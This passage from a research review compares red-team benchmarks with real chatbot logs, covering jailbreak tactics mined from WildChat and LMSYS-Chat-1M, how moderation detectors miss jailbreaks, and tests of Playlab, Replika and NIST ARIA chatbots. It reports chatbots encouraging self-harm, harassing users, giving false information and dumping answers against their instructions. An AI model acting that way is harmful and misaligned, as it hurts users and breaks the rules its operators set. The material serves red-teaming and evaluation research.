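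Prompts in a narrow collection are always more similar to one another than to those in a broad one, so this ratio is not strong evidence that the benchmarks lie outside real use. In the 20-topic example, the attacks had an average similarity of 0.20 to one another and 0.0575 to the log, a ratio of about 3.5, even though every attack had a close counterpart in the log. The logged conversations also had an average similarity of 0.0575 to one another.

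Kaur's comparison omits how similar messages in the LMSYS-Chat-1M sample are to one another. If that similarity were about 0.055, a benchmark prompt would be as similar to a typical real message as real messages are to one another. If it were 0.15, the benchmark prompts would be quite different from most of the log. The published similarities are compatible with either value.

Kaur also measured MMD and sliced Wasserstein distance, which take the spread of the log into account, and reports that they confirm the separation. But the two benchmarks were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the log (0.014 to 0.020). This can happen even when the log contains the topics of both benchmarks. If a second red team in the 20-topic example covered a different topic, the squared MMD between the two teams would be 0.30, about twice the distance from either team to the log that contains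 both topics.

Kaur concludes that the benchmarks sample a narrow and partly redundant region of possible attacks. The near-duplicates support the claim that the region is narrow. The distances don't show that the benchmarks repeat each other, since two overlapping benchmarks should be closer to each other than to a log of mostly unrelated requests.

Some details of the sample could have affected the result, though probably not enough to reverse it. Kaur removed duplicates from the log but used every benchmark prompt. If all of AdvBench's prompts came in families of ten near-copies with a similarity of 0.95, these copies would contribute only about 0.016 to the average of 0.18. Kaur also mentions no language filter in the methods. English accounts for 777,453 of the million conversations in the log, according to *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026).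 If the other conversations had no similarity to the benchmarks, removing them would raise the TF-IDF figure from 0.057 to about 0.073.

The same paper found that adversarial and explicit prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M tend to appear near the start of conversations, because many visitors were testing the models. A sample of first messages may therefore contain more hostile prompts than a sample of later ones. Kaur treats the log as ordinary use, but it contains both ordinary use and this kind of testing.

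Kaur acknowledges that these distances from ordinary use don't show how far the benchmarks are from real attacks. To measure that, researchers would need a large public collection of such attacks. Kaur knows of none and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

### Human red teams and conversations that users flagged

Kaur's comparison used lists of prompts. The most direct published comparison with human red-team dialogues is in *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google study in which 225 people attacked a chatbot in 8,360 dialogues. A program wrote the instructions for each dialogue by combining a rule to break, a level of aggression, a kind of use to imitate and, for some rules, a demographic group to target. The attackers chose their own topics.

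The researchers compared samples from STAR, Anthropic's 2022 collection and the 2023 DEF CON contest with conversations in which users of a commercial chatbot had flagged undesirable behaviour. They embedded the dialogues, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and sorted them into 20 clusters. The table gives shares calculated from their counts for six clusters. The last row adds up the smaller of the two shares in each of the 20 clusters, so identical collections would score 100%.

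| Cluster | Flagged by users | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Image analysis and software | 13.5% | <0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Refusals and AI training | 11.0% | 3.4% | 17.6% | 0.9% |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Gender and race bias | 2.1% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% |
| Passwords and account security | 2.6% | 0.2% | 12.3% | 0.3% |
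| Overlap with flagged conversations | 100% | 30% | 45% | 31% |

The gap is largest in the clusters for advice, software and cases where the chatbot couldn't respond. Together, these three hold 49% of the flagged conversations and less than 1% of the attacks. People who were unhappy with a chatbot had often asked it for everyday help, which the red teams rarely did.

The red teams' attacks also overlap little with one another. By the same measure, Anthropic's attacks overlap with DEF CON's by 37% and with STAR's by 41%, and DEF CON's overlap with STAR's by 34%. DEF CON's attacks are closer to the flagged conversations than to either of the other two sets of attacks. Combining several exercises would widen the range of attacks but still include little everyday advice.

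Weidinger and colleagues note that none of the red teams fully overlaps with the flagged conversations. They suggest this may be partly because STAR's restrictions kept its attackers from doing some things that users can, such as uploading a document. This would help explain the empty cell for image analysis and software. It is less convincing for advice, which people can request by typing.

These figures are rough. The researchers embedded the chatbots' replies along with the users' messages, and different collections involved different models, so a cluster of failed replies might reflect one product's stock apology. Weidinger and colleagues also warn that the writing styles of users and red-teamers may affect the embeddings. Reducing the embeddings to two dimensions can further distort the distances between them, and a different number of clusters would give different percentages.

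The flagged conversations leave out mistakes that users didn't notice, so they are not a random sample of use. But known complaints are arguably a better target for a red team than all traffic, because each represents a failure that testers might have found.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) compares the form of conversations instead of their subject. It covers 2.2 million conversations, including WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and data from both DEF CON contests, and measures features such as length, vocabulary and how well the text can be compressed. Conversations with toxic messages were barely more complex than the rest. The largest difference was in length. If one message were drawn at random from each group, the one from the toxic group would be longer about 60% of the time.

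Creo and colleagues compared whole collections and found the largest differences between the two DEF CON contests, which drew on the same community but set different tasks. They also read a sample from the contests and from a site for sharing ChatGPT conversations. Most of it contained no attempted jailbreak, because people were asking general questions or trying out the system, perhaps before attacking it.

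This study shows that attacks can look simple, but it can't show how closely they match ordinary use, because it counted any conversation in which the user wrote something toxic as an attempted jailbreak. That criterion would include an explicit story but might miss a polite request for a poison recipe.

### Similar subjects, different purposes

An embedding can place a red-teamer's question about painkillers beside a carer's because the two questions share most of their words. It can also place a dangerous request disguised as fiction among requests for help with novels. *JailbreakHunter* (2024), which describes a tool for finding attacks in large logs, lists the fact that jailbreaks can hide among normal conversations as one of the main difficulties. Harmless messages can also look like attacks. WildJailbreak includes 78,710 harmless prompts that its creators wrote, with the help of language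 models, to resemble jailbreaks.

A chatbot is equally likely to fail on two identical first messages because it cannot tell them apart. The sender's purpose still affects the rest of the conversation. A carer who gets a vague answer may give up, while a red-teamer will invent a new story and try again.

A cross-tabulation makes such differences visible. The analyst labels every conversation by topic, intent and interaction mode, then counts the matches in each group. Suppose the developer with 1,000 logged conversations and 200 attacks does this for intent and mode:

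| Intent and mode | Logged conversations | With a close attack | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use, typed | 830 | 45 | 5.4% |
| Ordinary use, with a file | 150 | 0 | 0% |
| Misuse and attacks, typed | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| All | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |

The red team covered hostile conversations well, which the overall figure of 6% did not show. When the developer reads the 45 ordinary conversations that matched, she finds that they share only a subject with the attacks. If she counts only matches with the same intent, coverage of the whole log falls to 1.5%. If only 40 of the 150 matched attacks lie near a hostile conversation, the share of attacks that match a logged conversation falls from 75% to 20%.

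Some groups also deserve more attention than their size suggests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) weights test results by estimates of how many people use each chatbot, how common a problem is and how serious it is. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell short in 12.5% of simulated conversations with teenagers about suicide attempts. After weighting, the estimated burden was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because far more teenagers use its platform. A simple count of matching conversations would have missed this difference. However, the inputs are rough proxies, and according to the paper, the result is not a probability of harm.

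Intent is the hardest of the three labels to assign. Creo and colleagues used toxicity instead because they thought intent was too difficult to measure reliably in real logs. The developer can allow for this by adding an "unclear" label and reporting a range. If five of her 45 ordinary matches might have been attacks, between 1.5% and 2% of the log has a close attack with the same intent.

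## Harmful conversations and attacks found in real user data

Researchers can also start from real conversations in which users attacked a chatbot or encountered a failure, then check whether prepared tests contain anything similar. This can reveal problems that no test designer thought of, but the results depend on how the conversations were collected.

### Attack tactics in two public logs

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, the University of Washington and two other universities, searched WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M for tactics users had devised to get past a chatbot's safeguards. The researchers started with single-turn conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt or the reply as harmful. They sent the prompts to a model with only light safety training and kept the 16,854 that drew a harmful reply.

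The researchers read about 200 of the prompts and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then separated the underlying request from the tactics in every prompt and defined any new tactics it found. It listed 105,438 tactics, many of which were the same idea in different words. The researchers embedded the definitions and grouped those with similar embeddings into 5,688 clusters.

| Source | Prompts | Tactics per prompt | Tactics | Clusters |
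|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both logs | 16,854 | 6.26 | 105,438 | 5,688 |
| WildChat | 8,981 | 6.93 | 62,218 | 3,903 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 7,873 | 5.49 | 43,220 | 2,526 |
| Published jailbreak templates | 666 | 6.57 | 4,378 | 510 |
| Sample of HH-RLHF | 500 | 1.77 | 884 | 66 |

The 5,688 clusters from the logs are hard to compare with the 66 from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection, because the logs supplied 34 times as many prompts. The jailbreak templates are a fairer comparison because only 666 of them produced 510 clusters. Anthropic's crowdworkers evidently used far fewer tactics per message. Part of the difference comes from selection, because the researchers kept only logged prompts that had worked on a model, which probably favoured elaborate ones.

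The two logs also differ from each other. Their separate cluster counts add up to 6,429, 741 more than the combined count. If the clusters stayed the same when the researchers merged the logs, about 741 appeared in both, or 29% of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 19% of those in WildChat. In that case, each log lacked most of the tactics in the other. A third log would probably add more, so a red team that wants to cover every kind of tactic doesn't know how many there are.

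Coverage could be much higher if it were measured by conversations instead of clusters. A red team that tested only the 100 most common tactics might cover most of the attacks in a log while missing 98% of the clusters.

The researchers then had a program combine the users' tactics into new attacks on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. Against GPT-4, these attacks succeeded for 79.9% of the requests, barely more than the 78.6% for PAIR, an existing automated method. The users' tactics mainly made the attacks more varied. When the researchers tried to find between one and five distinct successful attacks on the same request within 30 tries, the average success rate was 60.1%, compared with 44.9% for PAIR.

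### Detectors and the prompts they miss

The search for tactics could find only conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) had already tested such detectors on real chatbot prompts. They randomly sampled first messages that visitors sent to the Vicuna demonstration over two weeks in spring 2023. Four researchers labelled the messages, with help from a program that set aside those very unlikely to be toxic. Of the 10,166 messages in the final collection, 7.1% were toxic and 1.75% were jailbreaks.

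The table shows how existing detectors did on half of the collection. It also shows results for a small language model that Lin and colleagues trained twice, once on six older collections and once on the other half of their own.

| Detector | Toxic prompts caught | Flags that were correct | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 2.7% | 90.9% | 1.2% |
| OpenAI moderation | 11.7% | 84.3% | 10.5% |
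| ToxDectRoBERTa | 22.4% | 75.9% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 77.3% | 6.3% | 60.5% |
| Small model, older collections | 37.2% | 50.2% | 5.1% |
| Small model, ToxicChat | 68.7% | 75.9% | 83.5% |

HateBERT caught the largest number of toxic prompts, but about 15 of every 16 prompts it flagged were harmless. Lin and colleagues blame the older training data, much of which came from social media. People there state their views directly, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, so a toxic request can look polite. The two versions of the small model support this explanation, since they differed only in their training data. But the successful version was trained on data from the same website and fortnight as the test prompts, and might do worse with another chatbot's users. The test half also contained only about 90 jailbreaks.

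If OpenAI's tool missed close to nine in ten hostile prompts in the WildTeaming search, the 5,688 clusters are a serious undercount. The WildTeaming researchers knew that the tool missed subtle prompts, so they also included conversations where it had flagged only the reply.

Published toxicity rates also depend on the detector. Yan and colleagues report that OpenAI's tool flagged 2.9% of users' messages in ShareChat, while Detoxify flagged 4.1% of those in languages it supports. They also cite rates of 6.05% for WildChat and 3.08% for LMSYS-Chat-1M, both from OpenAI's tool. LMSYS-Chat-1M drew partly on the Vicuna demonstration, where human reviewers had judged 7.1% of first messages toxic.

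Later projects have reused these data more often than they have repeated the experiment. ToxicChat is one of eight test sets in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026). *ExpGuard* (2026), which trains a detector for specialised subjects, adds prompts from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and uses labels from OpenAI's tool to balance harmful and harmless ones, which may pass on the tool's blind spots. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), detectors generally did worse on 145 new prompts than on 1,300 public ones, but the researchers wrote the new prompts themselves. Nobody appears to have tested current detectors on a fresh random sample of user prompts.

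### Everyday questions about security

Cybersecurity is a standard subject for red teams, who usually ask for malware or ways to break into accounts. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked at what WildChat's users asked about it. They removed very long prompts, prompts with familiar jailbreak openings and conversations flagged as toxic. Three language models then sorted the remaining 1.7 million English prompts and found 14,727 about digital security or privacy, just under 1%. In a check on 500 hand-labelled prompts, the models found 86% of the relevant ones, and 98% of the prompts they selected were relevant.

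The researchers used nine categories, and a prompt could belong to more than one:

- network and system security (4,847)
- application and data security (4,552)
- system compromise and exploitation (3,147)
- account management (2,442)
- data privacy and ethics (2,239)
- social engineering, such as scams (1,960)
- emerging technologies (1,132)
- platform rules (377)
- online harassment and safety (336)

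Kim and colleagues then read 50 prompts from each category, 450 in total. In a third of them, users asked for general knowledge, including answers to exam questions. Another 21% were requests for help with problems such as a blocked account, and 12% were about self-defence, such as writing a reply that would waste a scammer's time. Users asked for help with an attack or with getting around a restriction in only 31 prompts (6.9%).

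That 6.9% is not the rate in the log, because the researchers read about one in seven of the harassment prompts but only one in 97 of the prompts about networks, and they had already removed many hostile conversations. The sample is more useful for showing what kinds of questions a test made only of malware requests would leave out.

To measure answer quality, Kim and colleagues chose 270 prompts that asked for advice and sent each one ten times to each of five models. Three models graded the answers against checklists the researchers had reviewed. GPT and Gemini each gave their own answers the highest marks, so the researchers averaged the three grades. GPT-5.5 scored at least seven out of ten on 98% of the prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 94% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91%. The open models Qwen 3 and Llama 4 reached that score on 77% and 47%.

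Many of the worst answers contained nothing dangerous. Llama 4 mistook "dox" (to publish someone's private details) for the antibiotic doxycycline. It also wrongly claimed that Google Workspace can delete inactive accounts automatically. A red team that records only forbidden content would count both answers as safe. Most models scored lowest on platform rules and online harassment, the two smallest categories, so a small random sample of the log would contain few of the questions that models answered worst.

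### Screenshots of companion chatbots

Research websites collect few conversations with companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners, but some users post screenshots of these conversations. In *RICoTA*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025) made a test from posts showing conversations with Luda, a Korean chatbot with the persona of a female student. Luda became popular in early 2021, but its owners withdrew it for a long period after users provoked it into offensive replies.

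An earlier project had collected 639 screenshots from a fan forum, and three Korean speakers had labelled the user's purpose in each. Choi and colleagues dropped 30 that the labellers disagreed on. Software converted the remaining 609 images into text, and a hired worker corrected the errors, restored missing emojis and marked who was speaking.

In 300 of the 609 conversations, the user was not testing Luda. Of the rest, 109 were technical tests, and 70 raised social controversies to see how Luda would react. In 59, users treated Luda as a dating game or tried to "tame" it by training it to behave as they liked. Another 51 involved hate speech or harassment, and 20 were attempts to extract personal information. A benchmark of requests for dangerous instructions would contain few conversations like these.

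Choi and colleagues showed GPT-4 each conversation with the title of the post and asked it to choose the user's purpose from the six options. They couldn't easily replay the conversations to a new chatbot, because it wasn't clear where to cut them off and let it reply. GPT-4 was right 38% of the time, whereas answering "no test" every time would have scored 49%. It labelled too many casual conversations as tests, so a researcher who used it to count attacks in a log would probably have counted too many. GPT-4 is now an old model, and even the human labellers agreed only moderately (0.60, where 1 is perfect). The task also measures whether a model recognises a user's purpose, not whether it would reply safely.

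Screenshots can also show harm that the user did not seek. For *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 35,390 posts and conversation excerpts that 10,149 users of the companion chatbot Replika had shared on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. They found harmful behaviour by the chatbot in 10,371 (29.3%) of these posts and excerpts, including harassment, verbal abuse, false information, privacy violations, encouragement of self-harm and "relational transgressions". A tester who uses a new account for an afternoon would be unlikely to reproduce harm that depends on months of attachment.

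### Failures that became public

Incident reports cover products that are missing from both research logs and fan forums, such as the customer-service chatbots of a parcel company and a car dealer. For *RealHarm* (2025), Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues at Giskard AI reviewed more than 700 incidents from the public AI Incident Database and other sources. They kept the 68 failures that involved a text chatbot, had credible evidence, could harm the organisation running the chatbot, and had all or much of the conversation on public record. They also wrote a corrected version of each conversation in which the chatbot behaved properly.

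The main harm to the organisation was damage to its reputation in 87% of incidents, legal liability in just over 10%, and financial loss in only two cases. These figures don't cover harm to users. They partly result from the method, because a failure that reaches the news has usually damaged a reputation already.

A red team can learn more from the kinds of failure. False or invented information was the most common, at more than a third of incidents. Le Jeune and colleagues attribute 76% of incidents to flaws in the model, 9% to technical faults and only 15% to intentional abuse. As with the tenant's rental contract, nobody had attacked the Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer false information about a discount, which led the customer to overpay.

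The researchers ran ten moderation systems on the 68 failures and the 68 corrected versions. They also tried three general-purpose models as moderators. The table shows a selection.

| System | Failures caught | Corrected versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| LangChain's evaluator | 47 | 8 |
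| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 5 |

LLM Guard caught 76% of the failures but also flagged 51% of the corrected conversations. (The paper gives LLM Guard's false positive rate as 40% because it divides false alarms by all alarms instead of by all safe conversations.) Content filters are designed to detect abusive or dangerous text, so they can miss failures such as a false statement about a discount. Many of the systems also processed only one message or the latest exchange. GPT-4o did best, but it had a large advantage because it received the whole conversation and its instructions included *RealHarm*'s own list of hazards.

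### Why these collections can't give a failure rate

A single authentic conversation can prove that a kind of failure exists. Screenshots need some care, because a user may have cropped out the message that asked for the offensive reply. The proof also applies only to the version of the chatbot that the user was talking to. Creo and colleagues found that replies in WildChat became less toxic in June 2023 while the toxicity of users' messages stayed about the same, and they attribute the change to model updates.

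To estimate a rate, researchers also need to know how likely each conversation was to enter the collection. Let r be the share of all conversations that contain harm, and suppose that harmful conversations are s times as likely as others to be included. The harmful share of the collection is then:

s·r / (s·r + 1 − r)

In the Replika collection, 29.3% of the posted conversations were harmful. If users were equally likely to post harmful and harmless conversations, the harmful share of all conversations would also be 29.3%. If they were ten times as likely to post harmful ones, it would be 4%, and if they were 100 times as likely, it would be 0.4%. But people may also hide conversations that embarrass them. If they were half as likely to post harmful ones, the share would be 45%. Nobody has measured how much more or less likely users are to post harmful conversations, and Zhang and colleagues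 caution that the excerpts show moments users found worth sharing, not the full range of daily use.

WildChat could contain too many attacks and too few conversations about suicide or abuse at home, because of who visits its website and what its consent notice may discourage them from writing. ShareChat's users saw no such notice, but they may have chosen not to share their worst conversations, though its lower toxicity rate doesn't prove that they did. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which analyses both collections, warns that comparisons between them also reflect differences in geography and model version.

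A single dataset can have biases in opposite directions. *@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of public exchanges with the chatbot Grok on the social network X, calls its toxicity rate a conservative lower bound because moderators may have deleted the worst replies before the data was collected. But it also says that its sampling may favour controversial topics, which could raise the rate. The size of each effect is unknown, so the true rate may not be higher than the measured one.

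It is even harder to estimate a rate from incident reports, since they include no ordinary conversations to compare the failures with. The mix of causes in them may also be unrepresentative. If a failure caused by abuse were five times as likely to become public as any other, the 15% in *RealHarm* would correspond to 3.4% of all failures. If it were a fifth as likely, perhaps because companies keep successful attacks quiet, the figure would be 47%.

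Combining the collections wouldn't remove these biases, because some failures are likely to be missing from all of them. The tenant thanked the chatbot for its wrong answer, so he had no reason to post a screenshot or call a newspaper. His conversation might be in a log, but a search for toxic text wouldn't find it.

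## Testers and users compared on the same chatbots

Comparisons of red-team dialogues and user logs usually draw the two from different chatbots, as in the study by Weidinger and colleagues, so some of the differences may come from the models rather than the people. Two projects avoid this problem by recording what testers and users did with the same systems. In one, teachers tried out chatbots they had built for their students and colleagues. In the other, NIST had one group attack a set of applications and another group use them normally.

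### Teachers who tested their own chatbots

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, followed 87 educators who took an online course about AI in higher education. One assignment was to build and test a chatbot on Playlab, a website where people write a chatbot's instructions in ordinary language and share the chatbot as a link. Releasing it was optional. The educators built 214 chatbots, including tutors and assistants for questions about course policy, and 36 reached their intended audience.

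Playlab keeps a transcript of every conversation. Between February 2025 and July 2026, builders held 713 conversations with the chatbots they had built, other educators on the course held 125, and end users held 902. *EduWild* probably covers the same chatbots, although its counts for builders and other educators differ slightly.

The builders were ordinary testers, not a recruited red team. The course had taught them to judge an AI's answers, and they often checked whether the chatbot did its job, for example by posing as a student and asking when classes began. The median educator held three test conversations, while the five most active held half of the 713 conversations. Builders did no substantive testing on 19% of the chatbots. For 61% of the chatbots they did test, they held all their conversations on a single day before release.

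### Coverage by bot-intent pair

To compare the builders with the end users, Xiao and colleagues labelled each user message as desired use, adversarial use or neither. They sorted the adversarial messages by intent: seeking answers, having the chatbot ghostwrite work, probing its boundaries, attempting a jailbreak, or evading detection (presumably of AI-written work). They also labelled the chatbots' replies as successes or failures.

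"Adversarial" is a broad label here. A student who asks a tutor for the answer may not know that her teacher told it to give only hints, so some of these requests could count as ordinary use. Ghostwriting is closer to misuse, but only the boundary probes and jailbreaks clearly target the chatbot's restrictions.

A bot-intent pair is one chatbot and one intent that appears at least once in end users' messages to it. Builders have covered a pair if their own conversations with that chatbot include the same intent. Suppose students ask a maths tutor for practice questions, demand the answers to their homework and ask it to write an essay. Others ask a syllabus assistant about deadlines and try to make it discuss politics. That makes five pairs, two desired and three adversarial. Builders who had tried only practice questions, deadlines and politics with the same chatbots would have covered both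 desired pairs and one of the three adversarial ones.

Unlike distances between embeddings, this measure doesn't depend on wording. It also keeps the chatbots separate, so a teacher's demand for answers from one tutoring chatbot doesn't count as a test of another. But an intent that appears once counts as much as one that appears a hundred times.

Builders had tried 91% of the desired pairs that later appeared among end users. But end users produced 23 adversarial pairs across 14 chatbots, and builders had tried only six of these (26%). Four of the six were boundary probes. Builders had tried answer seeking on two of the eight chatbots where end users did, which must account for the other two. So no builder had tried ghostwriting, a jailbreak or detection evasion on a chatbot whose users later tried it.

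### Reasons for the difference

Some of the gap between 91% coverage of desired use and 26% coverage of adversarial use may come from how coverage was measured. The five adversarial intents are fairly specific, but it isn't clear how finely the researchers divided desired use. If they treated it as a single category, a builder could cover it with one ordinary question. If adversarial use were also counted as a single category, its coverage would rise to 50%, because builders had made some adversarial attempt on seven of the 14 chatbots.

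The number of conversations also matters. End users held an average of 25 conversations with each released chatbot, while builders held about four with each chatbot they tested, though they may have held more with the ones they released. If builders and users behaved identically and 5% of all conversations included a request for answers, such a request would have a 72% chance of appearing at least once in 25 conversations, but only a 19% chance in four. With fewer conversations, builders would therefore miss most of the pairs that users produced. Desired use is so common that it would nearly always appear in both groups' conversations.

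For each chatbot, researchers could randomly sample as many end-user conversations as its builder had held in testing. If these samples also contained about six of the 23 pairs, the small number of tests would explain the gap.

The share of failures of each type is better evidence that end users and builders behaved differently, because it doesn't automatically rise with the number of conversations. Answer dumping, in which a chatbot gives a student the solution instead of helping them find it, made up 38% of failures with end users but only 4% with builders. We would expect this difference if students often asked for answers and teachers rarely did.

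Chatbots already instructed not to give direct answers accounted for 92% of the end users' answer-dumping failures. The teachers had foreseen the problem and written a rule against it, but most had not tried to break the rule. The 92% doesn't show how often such rules fail, because it leaves out the times a chatbot with the rule withheld an answer. The figure may also be high partly because the researchers judged replies against each chatbot's instructions, so a chatbot without the rule could give an answer without it counting as a failure.

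### Small counts and uncertain labels

With only 23 adversarial pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the 26% runs from about 13% to 46%. That interval is too narrow, because several pairs can come from the same chatbot and are not independent. Playlab's links are also anonymous, so nobody can tell whether two conversations came from the same person. One student could have produced three of the 23 pairs by trying ghostwriting, a jailbreak and detection evasion.

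A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, assigned the labels. Two researchers had first labelled a tenth of the data by hand, and their agreement on messages, corrected for chance, was 0.89. Agreement between the model and a human checker was lower, at 0.71. That is good enough for estimating overall proportions, but a single wrong label can create a false pair. If the model mislabelled 1% of innocent messages as boundary probes, a chatbot that received 100 innocent messages would have a 63% chance of having at least one false pair. False pairs would be more common for end users than for builders, because end users wrote more messages to each released chatbot.

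Testers and users may also have talked to different versions of the same chatbot. Playlab keeps no history of changes to a chatbot's instructions, so the comparison can't rule out that a teacher found a failure, rewrote the instructions and released a different version. The failure would then appear only in the teacher's tests, which is how testing should work.

Most of these objections do not undermine the broad finding that teachers mainly tested what they hoped students would do, while some students used the chatbots in other ways. It is uncertain how large this gap is or whether it would be similar in another course.

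### The amount of testing

Chatbots that were tested more did not fail less often after release. Across the 36 released chatbots, Spearman's ρ between the number of test conversations and the failure rate was 0.05, on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). Useful testing should have produced a negative correlation. Failure rates also did not differ significantly between builders who repeatedly revised their chatbots and those who explored them casually.

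Thirty-six chatbots are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from testing, since an approximate 95% interval for ρ runs from −0.3 to 0.4. Teachers may also have tested more when a chatbot was complicated or kept going wrong, which could hide an improvement. The failure rate also depends partly on the users, since a homework tutor will attract more people looking for answers than a campus guide will.

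Xiao and colleagues conclude that the teachers "tested the right amount for the wrong distribution". Their data fit that explanation but don't establish it. That would require showing that chatbots whose builders had tried answer seeking later gave away fewer answers, but builders had tried it on only two of the eight relevant chatbots. The data provide even less evidence about whether the amount was right, since the median teacher held three conversations.

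### Field testing as a method

Teachers who test their own chatbots know what the chatbots are for and want them to work. Field testing instead recruits people to use a system as they normally would, without instructions to attack it. Researchers can then ask these people questions, which they can't do with the users recorded in anonymous logs.

Schwartz and colleagues planned the field testing in NIST's ARIA pilot to show how often people encounter helpful or harmful information in regular use, how they perceive it, whether perceptions differ between groups, and what people intend to do next. The last question matters in a case like that of the tenant with the rental contract, because a log would end with his thanks and not show whether he was about to send his notice. If he were a field tester, researchers could ask him in a questionnaire. A trained annotator could separately check the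 answer against the contract and find the error he had missed.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. Every application had to go through field testing, red teaming and model testing, in which a script sends the same few prompts to an application. The scripts had three prompts about television, eight about meals and five about travel. One prompt was a request for a Fourth of July barbecue suitable for someone with a nut allergy.

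NIST (2025) reprints the instructions that testers received for the three scenarios:

| | Red teamers | Field testers |
|---|---|---|
| General aim | "Break" the application's guardrails | Chat until they have the information they need |
| Television | Extract spoilers, or make the application withhold harmless information | Learn about a series without reading spoilers |
| Meals | Get recipes with forbidden ingredients, or make it withhold requested content | Plan a meal that suits their own diet or tastes |
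| Travel | Make it state false information confidently | Plan a trip they might take |
| Questions afterwards | Attacks tried, attacks that worked, effort required | Quality of the information, trust, likely next steps |

Spoilers stand in for private or dangerous information that a chatbot should withhold. This lets researchers study attacks without asking anyone to seek dangerous material. But someone trying to find out how a series ends may behave differently from someone trying to make a weapon.

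### Testers and annotators

The red teamers entered an online contest in September and October 2024. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled in the contest, which was open to any adult living in the United States. The organisers specifically invited people who worked in AI, cybersecurity, law and policy, among other fields. NIST's *ARIA Red Teamer Orientation* encouraged the red teamers to attempt each scenario several times and listed the attack success rate among its measures.

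NIST's *ARIA Field Tester Orientation* instead asked field testers to "interact as you normally would" and describe their impressions. Before each assigned scenario, they also had a session with an application on any topic they liked.

Far fewer people contributed to the published scores than enrolled. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how NIST calculated scores for three of the seven applications from annotations of 196 sessions and questionnaires completed by 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. NIST annotated 508 dialogues in the whole pilot. Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations, each covering one category of questions, such as risk or usefulness.

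The annotators initially answered yes 185 times and no 445 times when asked whether a dialogue had violated a guardrail, so 29% of their definite answers were yes. They could not decide in another 111 cases. NIST also gives a smaller set of "calibrated" judgments, presumably made after the annotators had agreed on a common standard. Of these 267 judgments, 49 (18%) were yes. Neither set separates red teamers from field testers, so the comparison between the two groups depends on the scores.

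### Scores for red teamers and field testers

The scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means a greater risk that the application is invalid or unreliable.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each application got its worst score from a different kind of testing. This appears to be a good reason to use all three, since a developer who only ran a red team would have missed the worst results for television and meals. But Greenberg and colleagues warn that the scores don't account for uncertainty and shouldn't be used to rank models, and that the high score for scripted meal prompts comes from small samples. They suggest that users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, that the application may handle scripted prompts badly, or that the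 scripts may not resemble the way people plan meals.

The high field-testing score for television depends on the use of a median instead of a mean. Each score in the last two columns is the mean of an annotators' score and a score from the testers' questionnaires. To get the questionnaire score, NIST took the mean of the items for red teamers but the median for field testers. The television application's five items scored 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0, which have a median of 5.00 and a mean of 3.33. With the mean, its field-testing score would fall from 4.29 to about 3.46, just below the red-team score. Red teaming would then have the higher score for all three applications.

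The two groups also answered different questionnaires. Red teamers' scores were based on the number of successful attacks and the relevance of the replies, while field testers' scores covered helpfulness, accuracy, completeness, satisfaction and safety. But the annotators answered many of the same questions about both groups' dialogues, so their scores allow a fairer comparison. Each cell in the table below gives the red-teaming score first and the field-testing score second.

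| Annotators' judgment | Travel | Television | Meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail violation | 3.87 / 3.42 | 5.40 / 3.26 | 4.24 / 2.50 |
| Did not work as claimed | 2.11 / 0.72 | 3.19 / 2.29 | 3.15 / 1.88 |
| User dissatisfaction | 3.64 / 1.14 | 3.95 / 3.06 | 3.26 / 1.79 |
| Out-of-date information | 3.18 / 2.81 | 3.59 / 4.11 | 3.35 / 5.12 |
| Low-value information | 4.69 / 7.41 | 4.69 / 7.42 | 4.69 / 7.42 |

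Red teamers were asked to cause guardrail violations, and their dialogues scored higher for violations than users' dialogues with every application. The difference was small for the travel application, possibly because its guardrail prohibited false information, which a chatbot can give without being provoked.

The dissatisfaction scores are harder to interpret because the same label can describe a success with red teamers and a failure with field testers. A red teamer who demands a spoiler and doesn't get one may look dissatisfied even though the application has done its job, while a field tester who asks for a recipe and gets a poor one has a better reason to complain.

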